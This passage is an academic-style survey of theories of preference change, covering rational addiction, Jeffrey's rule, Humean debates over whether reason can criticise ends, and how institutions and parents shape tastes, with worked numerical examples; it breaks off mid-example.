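The account of heroin does not match the experience of many smokers, who find that smoking makes them want the next cigarette more. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988) allowed for this by putting past consumption directly into the utility function. Past smoking makes the smoker worse off overall but makes each further cigarette worth more to her. The function itself never changes, and she knows it and plans ahead.

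Suppose someone will smoke for two years. With values in pounds and quantities in packets a week, let one more packet be worth:

In year one: 10 − packets in year one + 0.5 × packets in year two − 6

In year two: 10 − packets in year two + 0.5 × packets in year one

The 0.5 is the craving that each packet smoked in year one creates, and the 6 is the harm it does her in year two. She smokes up to the point where one more packet is just worth its price. If packets cost £4 in both years, she smokes four a week in year one and eight a week in year two.

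Now suppose she learns in year one that a tax will raise the price to £7 in year two. She will smoke four a week in year two, and she cuts down to two a week straight away, even though this year's price hasn't changed. Smoking now builds a craving that makes next year's cigarettes more enjoyable, but she will smoke fewer of them, so this benefit is smaller while the harm from smoking now is the same. A smoker who gave no thought to the future would smoke six a week in year one with or without the announcement. The model's distinctive prediction is that expected future prices affect consumption today.

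Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy looked for this effect in cigarette sales in American states between 1955 and 1985. In *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, first circulated in 1990, they estimated that a 10 per cent price rise lasting one year reduced sales by about 3 per cent that year and about 0.6 per cent the year before. A permanent 10 per cent rise reduced sales by 4 per cent at first and 7.5 per cent in the long run.

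Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst then applied the method to groceries. In *An Empirical Analysis of Milk Addiction* (2004), they found that milk, eggs and oranges also appeared rationally addictive. The method tests whether last year's and next year's consumption both help to predict this year's. They do for milk because the amount a country drinks changes slowly, whether or not anyone craves it. Becker's team had used prices to try to separate addiction from such gradual change, but Auld and Grootendorst's simulations showed that false positives were still likely when national or regional totals change slowly from year to year.

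In *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001), Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi found better evidence that smokers look ahead. They studied tax rises that American states had passed but not yet brought in. Sales went up, presumably because smokers were stocking up, but smoking went down. However, they showed that a smoker who also thinks about future prices, but keeps planning to quit next month and changing her mind when the month arrives, would do the same. Her preference between smoking and quitting on a given day depends on how near the day is, so a response to future prices is not enough to show that a smoker has one consistent ranking.

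The two models of addiction also differ on the effect of taxes. Stigler and Becker expected a tax to have little effect on harmful addictions. In Becker and Murphy's model, a permanent tax can eventually have a large effect, because consuming less in one year weakens the craving in the next. Both models assume fixed tastes, so evidence for one over the other shows how past use matters but does little to show that tastes are fixed. Becker and Murphy also held that people who care less about the future are more likely to become addicted. Caring less about the future looks very much like a difference in taste, and Stigler and Becker had written that they knew of no significant behaviour that such differences helped to explain.

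### Jeffrey's rule for learning

Philosophers have a more exact version of the idea that apparent changes of taste are really changes in something else. It comes from Richard Jeffrey, whose theory assigns a value to every complete way the world could be. The utility of a proposition X is the average value of the worlds in which X is true, weighted by how probable they are. When an agent becomes certain of some other proposition A, the rule is:

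New utility of X = old utility of "A and X"

Suppose a woman is considering a holiday in Florida. She values a trip in good weather at 100, a trip during a hurricane at −20 and staying at home at 30. If she thinks good weather is 75 per cent likely, the trip has a utility of 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × (−20) = 70, so she prefers to go. Then she learns that a hurricane is certain. The utility of the trip falls to −20, the old utility of "hurricane and trip", and she now prefers to stay at home. The values she gives the three outcomes have not changed. A forecast that made the hurricane 60 per cent likely would also change her mind, since the trip would then have a utility of 28, but Jeffrey's simple rule covers only information that is certain and needs an extension to handle such a forecast.

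The rule explains many changes of mind. But Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, point out that news can change people without giving them a reason. They imagine an outgoing person who receives a letter about the death of someone she loves and no longer wants to go to parties. A defender of Jeffrey's rule could say that she had always put a low value on going to parties after such a loss. We can check this, at least roughly, because the rule implies that her preferences after the news should match those she already had on the supposition that it was true. If she used to think that she would want company more than ever after a bereavement, and she was right about the preferences she had then, the letter changed her underlying preferences as well as informing her.

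Bradley (2008), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, compares three models, each of which covers more cases than the last by holding less about the agent fixed. In the simplest, only her information changes. The second also allows her prior beliefs to change but keeps her fundamental desires fixed. The most general lets those desires change too, so anyone who needs it must give up Stigler and Becker's thesis.

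### Erik at ninety

A constant utility function can also accommodate changes of taste that people expect. Pettigrew describes Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a free trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety, if he lives that long, in return for paying in an extra £50 this month. Erik would love the trip now, but he expects that he won't at ninety.

Suppose a thirty-year-old who likes rollercoasters is offered a ride when he is ninety. It would be silly for him to accept because he likes rollercoasters today. One explanation is that he values physical pleasure throughout his life and only the means of getting it change. A ride at thirty and a ride at ninety are then different options, and one utility function can rank the first high and the second low. Pettigrew compares this with money. If £10 buys more than $10 on Monday and less on Friday, someone who wants pounds on Monday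 and dollars on Friday has not changed her values. He also recalls that his brother, who hated broccoli, refused to learn to like it because he would then end up eating it.

Pettigrew accepts this treatment of Erik but doubts that it works for everyone. The method adds up how good each moment of a life is for the person living it at the time. He imagines a writer, Chinara, who will care a great deal about having finished a novel while she is writing it, but will stop caring once it is done. Finishing adds nothing to the sum, because she never has a finished novel at a time when she cares about having one. Yet it seems perfectly rational for her to start. The method can also make it too easy to give up one's values. It implies that someone should take a job if it would turn her into a person who suited it slightly better than her present self suits any other job, no matter how much it would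 change her. Pettigrew's own solution gives weight to the values a person has at different times.

In Erik's case, we can say what stays constant, and we could find out whether ninety-year-olds enjoy rollercoasters. When someone's values change more generally, the only constant may be that she likes getting whatever she prefers at the time. This is true of almost anyone and doesn't help predict what she will prefer next.

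### When a constant utility function says something

Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee in March and coffee over tea in June. Call whatever differs between the two months a state, and let utility depend on it:

| | In March's state | In June's state |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | 1 | 0 |
| Coffee | 0 | 1 |

One unchanging function now fits both choices, just as a constant liking for ice cream in hot weather and boots in cold weather fitted the purchases in July and January. The claim that tastes are constant can therefore be tested only if we restrict it. We should be able to measure the state without looking at the choice it is meant to explain. We should also specify what changes the state and in which direction it shifts behaviour. The same function should then predict choices that we did not use to construct it.

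A follower of Stigler and Becker would say that the commuter who started cycling when the fare went up came to like it because she got better at it, so each mile now takes her less effort. We can check whether she improved by timing her and taking her pulse. If practice is the whole explanation, someone who was already a fit and skilful cyclist should not grow fonder of cycling after being forced to commute by bicycle. If such people do grow fonder of it, the economist can still invent some other kind of skill, but he should have a way to measure that too.

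Stigler and Becker accepted one restriction, that economists using their approach must respect the law that people buy less of something when its price rises. This helps only if we can observe the price, and we can't observe the price of a unit of euphoria. Strohmaier and Messerli quote Bradley's reply that the suppositions needed to keep tastes constant "may well be as ad hoc as the assumptions about taste changes". They add that heroin is known to alter the brain, so anyone who thinks preferences are states of mind should expect it to alter some fundamental preferences. This would not persuade a behaviourist like Gul or Pesendorfer. Strohmaier and Messerli also think it is too easy to explain a puzzle by saying that someone's preferences changed, and they advise readers to try Stigler and Becker's kind of explanation first.

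Tyler Cowen's *Are All Tastes Constant and Identical?* (1989) criticised the claim that everyone's tastes are alike. If two people with the same income and education hear the same concerts, and only one comes to love music, Stigler and Becker can say that she is better at producing appreciation. But this only moves the difference from tastes to abilities, and economists still have to explain it. Stigler and Becker said they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

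In *Stigler-Becker versus Myers-Briggs* (2003), Bryan Caplan answered Stigler and Becker's complaint that differences in taste are a lazy explanation. He argued that psychologists already measure these differences with personality questionnaires. People's answers vary widely and help predict outcomes such as occupation, so an economist who cites them is not just inferring a taste from the behaviour he wants to explain. Adults' scores also tend to change slowly. Caplan's evidence counts against the claim that people have similar tastes, but gives some support to the claim that each person's tastes are fairly stable.

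### Dietrich and List on what people notice

Some preferences seem to change without new skills or new information. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, give the example of buyers who switched from large, comfortable SUVs to small cars when climate change became a political issue. The buyers had always known that SUVs used a lot of petrol, and the cars were as comfortable as ever. Dietrich and List suggest that these buyers had begun to care about fuel efficiency, which they used to ignore.

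In their model, an agent values an option by adding up its scores on the dimensions that currently motivate her. If the SUV scores 9 for comfort and 2 for efficiency, and the small car scores 5 and 8, a buyer motivated only by comfort prefers the SUV by 9 to 5. When efficiency starts to motivate her too, she prefers the small car by 13 to 11, even though the scores haven't changed.

*Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2010) offers a more general version without numbers. Suppose someone ranks combinations of properties in a cake, from best to worst: sweet and healthy, healthy only, sweet only, neither. If only sweetness motivates her, she prefers a sweet, unhealthy cake to a healthy one that isn't sweet. If health starts to motivate her too, perhaps after an illness, she prefers the healthy one. Her ranking of combinations of properties stays fixed, but her preferences between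 actual cakes depend on which properties motivate her at the time.

They give several reasons for not treating all such changes as learning. An agent who learns by Jeffrey's rule must already have assigned some probability to everything she might discover and had preferences about all of it, which is a demanding assumption to make about a car buyer. Becoming certain of something also rules out possibilities permanently, whereas people's concerns come and go. Someone may care about health on Monday, forget it at a party on Saturday and care again on Sunday.

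Dietrich and List recognise that, in their model, we could explain any reversal by saying that some new property had begun to matter. Stigler and Becker's model faces the same difficulty. Dietrich and List say their model would have content if we specified in advance which circumstances bring which properties to mind. Even a limit on the number of properties would give it some content. If at most three properties ever motivate a person at once, and an option either has each one or lacks it, she can sort her options into no more than eight ranks.

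A sharper test is a man trying to give up drinking who stays out of a bar because he expects that the wine would tempt him and he would drink it. Suppose his first choice is to sit in the bar with his friends and stay sober, his second is to stay at home, and his last is to go in and drink. If that ranking were fixed, he could go in, because he would still prefer to stay sober when he got there. By staying away, he shows that he expects his ranking to change. To keep it fixed, an economist would have to redescribe his options, for instance by saying that resisting wine all evening is so unpleasant that he would rather be at home. Gul and Pesendorfer built a theory of this kind in *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001). It does not fit a man who would enjoy a sober evening in the bar and stays away only because he knows he would drink.

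Dietrich and List concede that their own model can be restated with fixed preferences, defined over options as the agent perceives them. The car buyer's tastes would then stay the same, but the SUV would look different to her once she noticed its fuel consumption. They think psychologists may have to decide which description is better. A car dealer has less need to settle that question than to know whether buyers lack information or attention. He could ask customers how much petrol an SUV uses, then remind half of those who answered correctly of the figure. If the reminder changed what they bought, he would know that giving buyers the facts was not enough.

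## Whether reason can criticise ultimate ends

Suppose a car buyer used to care only about comfort and now also cares about how much petrol a car uses. A dealer can find out what changed her preferences without asking whether she was right to change them. Followers of Hume would call her old preferences irrational only if they conflicted with one another or rested on a false belief, such as a mistaken belief about how much petrol the car used.

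### The Humean case

Hume took this view to its limit in his *Treatise of Human Nature*, writing that a man can prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger" without going against reason. We could detest such a man, and we would do well to stop him, but on Hume's view we could not show him that he had reasoned badly. Thoma (2017) notes in *Advice for the Steady* that scholars dispute whether Hume held the whole theory now named after him.

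One argument for the theory starts from Hume's suggestion that a person's reasons for acting eventually run out. If we ask a man why he exercises, he will say that he wants to stay healthy. If we ask why he wants that, he will say that illness is painful. If we then ask why he hates pain, he will have no further reason to give. Avoiding pain is one of his ultimate ends, meaning that he wants it for its own sake. He could be mistaken about whether exercise will keep him healthy, but it is hard to see how he could be mistaken in hating pain.

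Philosophers explain this difference in terms of "direction of fit". Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man going round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective writes "butter" and the man has picked up margarine, the detective should correct his notes. But if the man's own list says butter, he should go back to the shelf rather than change the list. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* applies the same contrast to the mind: beliefs are supposed to fit the world, while desires are supposed to make the world fit them. Someone who believes that malaria has disappeared is mistaken, but someone who wants it to disappear is not mistaken just because it hasn't.

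Sinhababu, in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, argues that nobody acts without a desire, and that reasoning can change a person's desires only if it starts from a desire she already has. On this view, a doctor can reason with a patient who refuses an unpleasant medicine if the patient wants to live, but not if the patient doesn't care about living or about anything that living would make possible.

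The argument from direction of fit proves less than it may seem to. Fears, like desires, are not true or false, yet we call someone's fear of a spider unreasonable when she knows the spider is harmless. A Humean can reply that fear is misplaced when there is no danger, and ask what could make an ultimate desire similarly misplaced. The obvious answer is that the person wants something that isn't good.

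### Lewis on desire and belief

David Lewis argued in *Desire as belief* (1999, first published 1988) that wanting something rationally is not a matter of believing it to be good. If it were, evidence about what is good would also be evidence about what to want. Lewis imagines a philosophy department choosing between two candidates. Neiss is your affable old friend, and Meane is disagreeable but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good. A belief seems to have moved you against all your desires. Lewis replies that some desires are cold. You want to hire the best candidate, even though you take no pleasure in the prospect of having Meane as a colleague.

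This is a fair reply, but it weakens the Humean position. If whatever moves people counts as a desire, it is true by definition that only desires move them. You might still have acquired your cold desire by reasoning about what is good. To rule that out, a Humean also needs Sinhababu's claim about reasoning.

Lewis also had a formal argument, and Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson set out its simplest version in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015). Measure desires and probabilities on the same scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that a rational person wants something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. Your beliefs about Meane might be as follows:

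| | Hiring Meane would be good | Hiring Meane would not be good |
|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Meane does not get the job | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The probability that hiring Meane would be good is 0.6, so you want it to degree 0.6. Lewis assumed that merely learning that Meane had got the job would not change how desirable you found it. The assumption holds at this point, because the news would leave only the top row, and the probability that hiring Meane was good would be 0.3 ÷ 0.5, which is still 0.6.

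A reliable colleague tells you that either Meane has got the job or hiring Meane would be good. This excludes only the bottom right-hand box, leaving a total probability of 0.8. The probability that hiring Meane would be good rises to 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75, and your desire has to rise with it. But if you then learn that Meane has got the job, the probability goes back to 0.6 and your desire has to fall. So learning that Meane has got the job changes how desirable you find hiring Meane, which contradicts the assumption. Lewis concluded that someone who learns from evidence in the usual way can't keep her desires matched to her beliefs about what is good.

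Bradley and Stefánsson reject the assumption that learning a statement is true leaves its utility unchanged. Lewis was using Jeffrey's theory, in which a statement's utility can represent how welcome the news of its truth would be. Once you know that Meane has the job, hearing it again is not news, so its utility becomes the same as that of any statement you were already certain of.

They still think the simple thesis is false if everything is either good or not good, with nothing in between. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed a better thesis, that a rational person wants things to the extent that she expects them to be good. Suppose one medicine will almost certainly help you a little and another has an even chance of curing you. You should want the second more, even though you are surer that the first will do some good.

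*Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) offers another way to avoid the proof's conclusion. Lewis assumed that "hiring Meane would be good" makes the same claim before and after you learn something. If what is good depends partly on your own state of mind, the claim can change as you learn, and your desire can continue to match your belief. Lewis thought this reply was too easy, because such claims would not be about objective goodness. Hájek and Pettit answer that several established theories of value make goodness depend on the person judging.

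A rational person's desires may well match her beliefs about what is good, but this does not show that reason can criticise her ends. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that many Humeans could accept that rationality requires this match, since "good" might mean whatever would satisfy the person's own considered desires. In that case, the man who cares more about his finger than about the world can easily meet the requirement.

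### Maurice's holidays

Humeans do at least allow us to criticise inconsistent preferences. In his book *Weighing Goods*, Broome argued that they are not entitled even to this. His example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences go round in a circle, so they are not transitive. But Maurice can explain them. Sightseeing bores him and mountains frighten him, but he would feel like a coward if he stayed at home when he could have gone mountaineering. He therefore distinguishes two ways of staying at home, and ranks his options from best to worst:

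1. Home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Home, having turned down mountaineering

Redescribing the options this way removes the circle, and we can't forbid it, because people often have good reason to do it. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, recalls Amartya Sen's example of a polite guest who takes a big apple rather than an orange, and an orange rather than a small apple. When only the two apples are on offer, he takes the small one, and nobody would call him irrational, because he is leaving the big one for his host.

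However, the same method can make anyone's preferences consistent. Suppose a man prefers red socks to blue, blue to green and green to red, and can't say why. We can still treat "red socks when the alternative was blue" and "red socks when the alternative was green" as different options, and put the first at the top of his ranking and the second at the bottom. Steele and Stefánsson observe that expected utility theory loses its force as a standard of rationality unless we have a principled way to decide when to redescribe options.

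Broome suggested two possible limits. We could treat outcomes as different only when it is rational to prefer one to the other, or we could accept any distinction but require people to be indifferent when nothing justifies a preference. Either limit would let us criticise the man with the socks, but both involve judging that some preferences are unreasonable in themselves, which Humeans say we can't do. Broome concluded that Humeans must either give up that view or accept that rationality permits any pattern of preferences among the options people actually face.

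James Dreier defended the Humeans in *Rational preference* (1996). He would ask Maurice to compare mountaineering with staying at home having turned down Rome. Maurice could never face that choice, but if he would prefer home, the difference between the two ways of staying there matters to him, and he is consistent. If he hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, or didn't care about the difference, he is irrational. Dreier doesn't need to decide whether the fear of looking like a coward is reasonable.

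Mamou objects that Dreier's question doesn't suit everyone. Mauricette has the same three preferences as Maurice for different reasons. She chooses mountaineering over home because she loves skiing, and Rome over mountaineering because she loves the city. But she chooses home over Rome because she would be homesick in Rome if she knew she could have stayed at home. Dreier would therefore have to ask her separately about visiting Rome when she could have stayed at home and visiting Rome when she couldn't, and in general he might have to ask people about every such combination. Mamou would rather have decision theorists take a description that includes everything the person cares about and check it for consistency, while a separate theory deals with which descriptions are correct. He concedes that objections to Humeanism could arise again in that theory.

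Dreier's approach lets the Humean escape Broome's dilemma, as long as what people care about is more than a pattern in their choices. Gul and Pesendorfer, who look only at choices, could not distinguish Maurice from the man with the socks. But Dreier's approach also makes consistency a weak test of rationality. If the man sincerely cares whether the alternative to his red socks was blue or green, a Humean has to call him rational too.

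### Future Tuesdays

The man in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) who is indifferent to future Tuesdays passes the test of consistency without redescription. He dreads pain on other days as anyone would, but he would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. He knows the agony will be just as bad on a Tuesday, and he has no strange beliefs about the calendar. Parfit thought the man irrational, because the fact that a pain will come on a Tuesday is no reason to care less about it.

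Sharon Street replied in defence of future-Tuesday indifference by imagining the man in more detail. In one version, his attitude changes at midnight, and he spends Tuesday trying to escape the operation he booked on Monday. This is more like a conflict between two people than a mistake by one. In another version, he is still indifferent when Tuesday comes. Street calls this man Indy and compares him to a Buddhist monk who can distance himself from the pain of hot coals. If Tuesday's pain doesn't make Indy suffer, he is sensible to book his operations for that day.

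Richard Chappell, in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), answers that Indy differs from the man Parfit had in mind. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice that pain had stopped bothering him and work out that it must be Tuesday. Indy responds to how pain affects him, whereas Parfit's man responds to the date. To separate the two, Chappell has Indy choose between suffering moderately on Wednesday and suffering intensely on Tuesday while a machine makes him think it is Wednesday, so that he can't distance himself from the pain. Choosing Wednesday would show that he does care about suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he will suffer more because of a date, and he no longer looks sensible.

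A Humean can still say that Parfit's man is rational and try to explain why we think otherwise. Everyone we have met dreads agony whatever the day, so if an acquaintance spoke like this we would suspect that he was confused. But many people still find the man irrational after accepting that he isn't confused, and Chappell's conclusion depends on that reaction. Someone who doesn't share it isn't contradicting themselves. How much the example counts against Humeans therefore depends on how far we trust our judgement about a person so unlike anyone we know.

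The midnight version raises a more general problem. Shemmer's *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* discusses Parfit's objection that subjectivists, who derive people's reasons from their desires, can't account for future reasons. On Monday the man has no desire to avoid agony on Tuesday, although he knows that he will soon have an overwhelming one. A Humean could require him to take that future desire into account, and would then have to decide how much weight to give it. But the Humean would then be criticising a man whose present desires are consistent, which Humeans don't usually allow.

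### Korsgaard on means and ends

Christine Korsgaard challenges Humeans on the claim that seems safest, that we should take the means to our ends. She argued in 1997 that this duty presupposes a reason to have the end. Suppose a man wants to count all the blades of grass in his town and needs a notebook to do it. If he has no reason to count the grass, it is hard to see why he should have a reason to buy the notebook. A Humean who replies that wanting to count the grass is reason enough is relying on a principle about ends, that we have reason to pursue whatever we want.

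Korsgaard also argued that Humeans can't explain how anyone could fail to take the means to his ends. In one of her examples, Howard needs a course of injections now if he is to live past fifty, but he refuses because he dreads needles. If a person's end is just what he most wants at the time, and his actions show what that is, then Howard most wanted to avoid the needles and did exactly what was needed, so Humeans can't call him irrational, though we may want to. A rule that people should take the means to their ends would not guide anyone if nobody could ever break it.

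Humeans can answer the point about Howard if, like Hausman and other mentalists, they refuse to infer people's ends from their actions. Howard may want above all to live but fail to act on that desire because he panics.

A Humean can give a different reply to the more basic argument, which is that rationality only forbids pursuing an end while believing that a certain step is necessary for it and refusing to take that step. The man can avoid this by buying the notebook or by giving up on the grass. Similarly, someone who believes that all swans are white and that she is looking at a black swan has to give up one of these beliefs, even if she has no good evidence for either. Broome, among others, has defended requirements of this form.

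This answers Korsgaard's argument, but it means decision theorists can offer less advice. When the train fare went up, the commuter's utilities favoured the bus. On this reading, she should either take the bus or stop having the preferences that make the bus best. If she wonders whether to care less about work, she is considering the second way of complying, and the requirement doesn't help her choose between the two.

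### Preferences about preferences

The commuter may be able to criticise her wants by appealing to other wants of her own. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates the craving and wants to act on his desire to stay clean instead. The other doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt thought this meant that only the first addict could be at odds with his own will.

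Jeffrey brought this idea into decision theory in 1974 with a smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but would prefer to have the opposite preference. Sen proposed in 1977 that people rank whole rankings. For the smoker, these would be:

- Ranking 1: smoking above abstaining
- Ranking 2: abstaining above smoking
- Ranking of rankings: Ranking 2 above Ranking 1

A contented smoker and a reluctant one both prefer smoking to abstaining, but the reluctant smoker would rather not have that preference. Both smoke, so an economist who records only their choices between smoking and abstaining will treat them alike. A doctor offering help to quit will want to know whether a patient is contented or reluctant.

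Humeans can welcome this kind of criticism because it compares the smoker's wants with one another, not with an outside standard. But a preference about preferences may have nothing to do with whether what is preferred is worth wanting. To adapt an example from Elijah Millgram, suppose a car salesman would sell more cars if he sincerely wanted one himself. He would like to have that desire, so he gets a hypnotist to give it to him. His second-order preference supports his desire for the car but gives him no reason to think the car is any good, so if he remembers the hypnotist, he would be foolish to spend his savings on it.

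One solution is to count only the second-order preferences that a person would have even if the new desire brought him no other benefit. This excludes the salesman, who wants the desire only for the commission, but not Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery and thinks badly of himself for it. Huck would rather be the kind of boy who wanted to turn Jim in. Most readers think his wish to help Jim is much better than his opinion of that wish, so a preference is not more reliable just because it is about other preferences.

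A Humean could then ask what Huck would prefer if he knew all the relevant facts and thought about them calmly and without error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses such "ideally considered preferences" as a possible measure of how well a person's life is going, and notes that there seems to be no easy way to work out what they would be. Huck's might well vindicate him. But Parfit's man already knows the facts and reasons without error, and he may be quite happy not to care about Tuesdays, so we can't criticise him by appealing to his own preferences.

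### Two sets of values

People who reflect on their values may also find that the answer depends on which values they use to reflect. Suppose the commuter now puts promotion first, and call her present utility function u. She is considering becoming someone who puts her friends first, with utility function v. She works out how her life would go in each case and scores both lives by both functions:

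| | A life lived by u | A life lived by v |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by u | 10 | 4 |
| Judged by v | 3 | 9 |

Suppose a person whose present values are represented by the utility function u is deciding whether to adopt new values, represented by v. If she maximises u, she should keep her present values, and if she maximises v, she should change them. To decide which function to maximise, she would need some way to evaluate the two options, and whichever function she used would rank itself higher. This is the circularity argument against using expected utility theory to choose ultimate values. It doesn't apply to every change of values, because changing them is sometimes the better option even by a person's present values.

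It would not help her that 10 is more than 9, because the units of a utility function are arbitrary. She could double the figures for v to 6 and 18 without changing what they represent. Adding up the columns fails for the same reason. With the original figures, the two lives tie at 13 each. If she doubles v, the life lived by v scores higher, by 22 to 16, and if she doubles u instead, the life lived by u scores higher, by 23 to 17. To add the scores fairly, she would first have to decide how much a unit of u matters compared with a unit of v, which is very close to the question she started with.

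The table shows that the commuter cannot work out which values to have by maximising utility. It does not follow that neither set of values is better. Someone who wonders whether her memory is reliable has to rely on it to recall how often it has been right, but there is still a fact about how reliable it is. Similarly, passengers cannot work out from a railway timetable where they ought to go, but that does not mean every destination is equally worth visiting. Whether the commuter could work out which values to have in some other way is a separate question.

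Thoma keeps these claims apart. She describes decision theory as Humean in the sense that it deals only with means, but adds that it need not be the whole of practical reason. Some other subject could include requirements on our ends. To show that there are no such requirements, a Humean needs the further premise that reason can only find means and detect false beliefs and inconsistencies. The arguments about direction of fit and motivation support that premise, and the Tuesday case is evidence against it.

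People who think that reason can criticise ends also need an argument, since the limits of decision theory do not show that another subject can answer the question. Parfit argued that some things, such as agony, give everyone reasons regardless of what they want, while Korsgaard tried to derive reasons from what being a rational agent involves.

Even if one of them is right, the commuter may not get an answer, because reason might rule out some ends and still permit both of the lives she is considering. The claim that agony matters on Tuesdays is much more plausible than the claim that reason requires everyone to put friends before promotion, or promotion before friends.

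## The case that institutions and experience form preferences

Even if reason permits the commuter to put either promotion or friends first, she probably didn't come to care about promotion by reasoning. She may have picked it up from her parents, or from ten years in an office where everyone notices who gets promoted. If she picked it up at the office, her job has shaped the values she now uses to judge it. An economist who takes workers' preferences as given will miss this effect of the job.

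### Bowles on what markets teach

Thomas Hobbes invited his readers to imagine men who had sprung out of the earth fully grown, like mushrooms, without ever having dealt with one another. Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, argued that most economists still think of people this way. In fact people grow up and work under rules about who gets what, which may be the rules of a market, a firm, a family or a state. These rules affect whom people meet, what they do together and what they can expect in return. Bowles described five ways in which they might also affect what people want:

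- Framing: people may choose differently from the same options when a market presents them. Someone who gets a service from the government may feel entitled to it, while someone who buys it is more likely to compare its price with other prices.
- Motivation: payment for an activity can change how much people want to do it for its own sake.
- Norms: a reputation for honesty is worth more among people who will deal with each other for years than among strangers who won't meet again.
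- Tasks: the work people do affects their values as well as their skills.
- Cultural transmission: economic life affects who raises and teaches children, and whom the children copy.

Some of the evidence Bowles collected suggests that these effects can be quick. Paul Breer and Edwin Locke gave people sets of tasks for less than four hours and found that their opinions had shifted even on subjects remote from the tasks, such as the individual's place in society. Leon Festinger described a factory worker who becomes a foreman and suddenly has to give orders. Giving orders conflicts with the opinions he held as a worker, and he soon adopts those of the other foremen. Bowles compares acquiring a preference to acquiring an accent. William Labov found in Philadelphia that people get their accents from friends and rivals rather than from teachers or radio announcers.

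Employers have a reason to care about their workers' preferences. A contract can specify someone's hours but not how hard she will try, so a firm gains if its staff take pride in their work. If they stay for decades, it also has time to encourage that pride. A greengrocer has no such interest in a passing customer's character. Bowles concluded that we should expect different kinds of market to affect people differently. *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences* models one such effect, in which people's attitudes to risk depend on how much market risk they have been living with.

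Bronk and Beckert (2022), in *The Instability of Preferences*, add that firms keep inventing products that nobody has ranked before. Consumers have to form a preference about each one, with help from advertisers, reviewers and friends. Stigler and Becker would reply that a new product is only a new way of getting something people already wanted.

An office worker who does as he is told may only be afraid of losing his job. Bowles therefore proposed that a preference has changed only if people carry it into situations unlike the one in which they acquired it. The worker would pass this test if he also became more deferential at home. The test rules out explanations based on the office's incentives, which don't apply at home, but not explanations based on beliefs, because someone who has learned at work that arguing is useless may well believe it at home too. Bowles also counts habits and ways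 of seeing a situation as preferences, so he could agree with Stigler and Becker on every fact about the worker and still disagree with them about whether his preferences had changed.

Bowles himself thought few of the five effects had evidence that would convince a confirmed sceptic. He also knew of no evidence that choices made under a market's influence persisted once that influence had gone.

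### Cyclists and their children

Bowles's idea about transmission comes partly from Erich Fromm and Michael Maccoby's study of a Mexican village. In settled times, villagers with an unusual character tended to be misfits. When the economy changed, some of them were well suited to the new conditions. They grew rich and influential, which gave them a say in how the next generation was brought up.

In Bowles's model, a taste can outlast the conditions in which it was useful, because people copy traits partly for their benefits and partly because they are common. Suppose the two influences have equal weight, and popularity is measured as the share of people who have the trait minus one half. A trait that 80 per cent of people share then has an advantage of 0.3 from popularity, so it can persist even if it leaves them up to 0.3 worse off than the alternative would.

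Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier gave parents a more active part in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (2001). Suppose everyone in a town is either a keen cyclist or a keen motorist. Each parent tries to pass on her own taste and succeeds with probability d. If she fails, the child copies an adult chosen at random. When a share q of the adults are cyclists, the chance that a cyclist's child becomes a cyclist is:

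d + (1 − d) × q

Parents choose how hard to try. Effort is costly, and they judge the child's future by their own tastes, which Bisin and Verdier call "imperfect empathy". Say that a cyclist would count it as a loss of 0.6 if her child became a motorist, a motorist would count the reverse as a loss of 0.3, and effort costs each of them d²/2. Effort matters only when the child would otherwise have copied the wrong sort of adult, so the best choices are:

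Cyclists: d = 0.6 × (1 − q)

Motorists: d = 0.3 × q

If 20 per cent of the town cycles, cyclists choose an effort of 0.48 and motorists only 0.06, because motorists can rely on the neighbours. In the next generation about 27 per cent cycle. The share keeps rising until two-thirds of the town cycles, at which point both groups make equal effort.

In this model, minority parents try harder to pass on their traits, which helps to explain how small religious communities survive. In Bowles's model, a minority is at a disadvantage because people copy what is common. The stronger effect may well differ from trait to trait. Either way, a policy can change a town's tastes without changing any adult's tastes. If the council builds safe cycle paths and motorists then object half as strongly to their children cycling, the share of cyclists eventually settles at 80 per cent.

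Some evidence fits the idea that tastes pass down through many generations. *The Cultural Geography of Choice* describes research from around the world which found that populations differ more in patience and willingness to take risks the longer ago they separated. But populations that separated long ago also tend to live in different climates and under different governments, so the correlation doesn't establish that parents passed on these tastes. Models of how tastes pass down also don't distinguish a taste from a belief. For example, a motorist's child might inherit a dislike of cycling, or just the opinion that it is dangerous.

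### Choosing an outlook

Bisin and Verdier's children take no part in deciding what they will like. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, suppose that adults do decide, by adopting "worldviews" that affect how they judge their experiences. Imagine a motorist who could learn to see her journey to work as a cyclist does:

| | Judged as a motorist | Judged as a cyclist |
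|---|---|---|
| Driving to work | 6 | 0 |
| Cycling to work | 2 | 10 |

She knows that whichever worldview she adopts will also determine how she travels. She values each one by a weighted sum:

(1 − λ) × how the resulting journey looks from the new worldview + λ × how it looks from her present one

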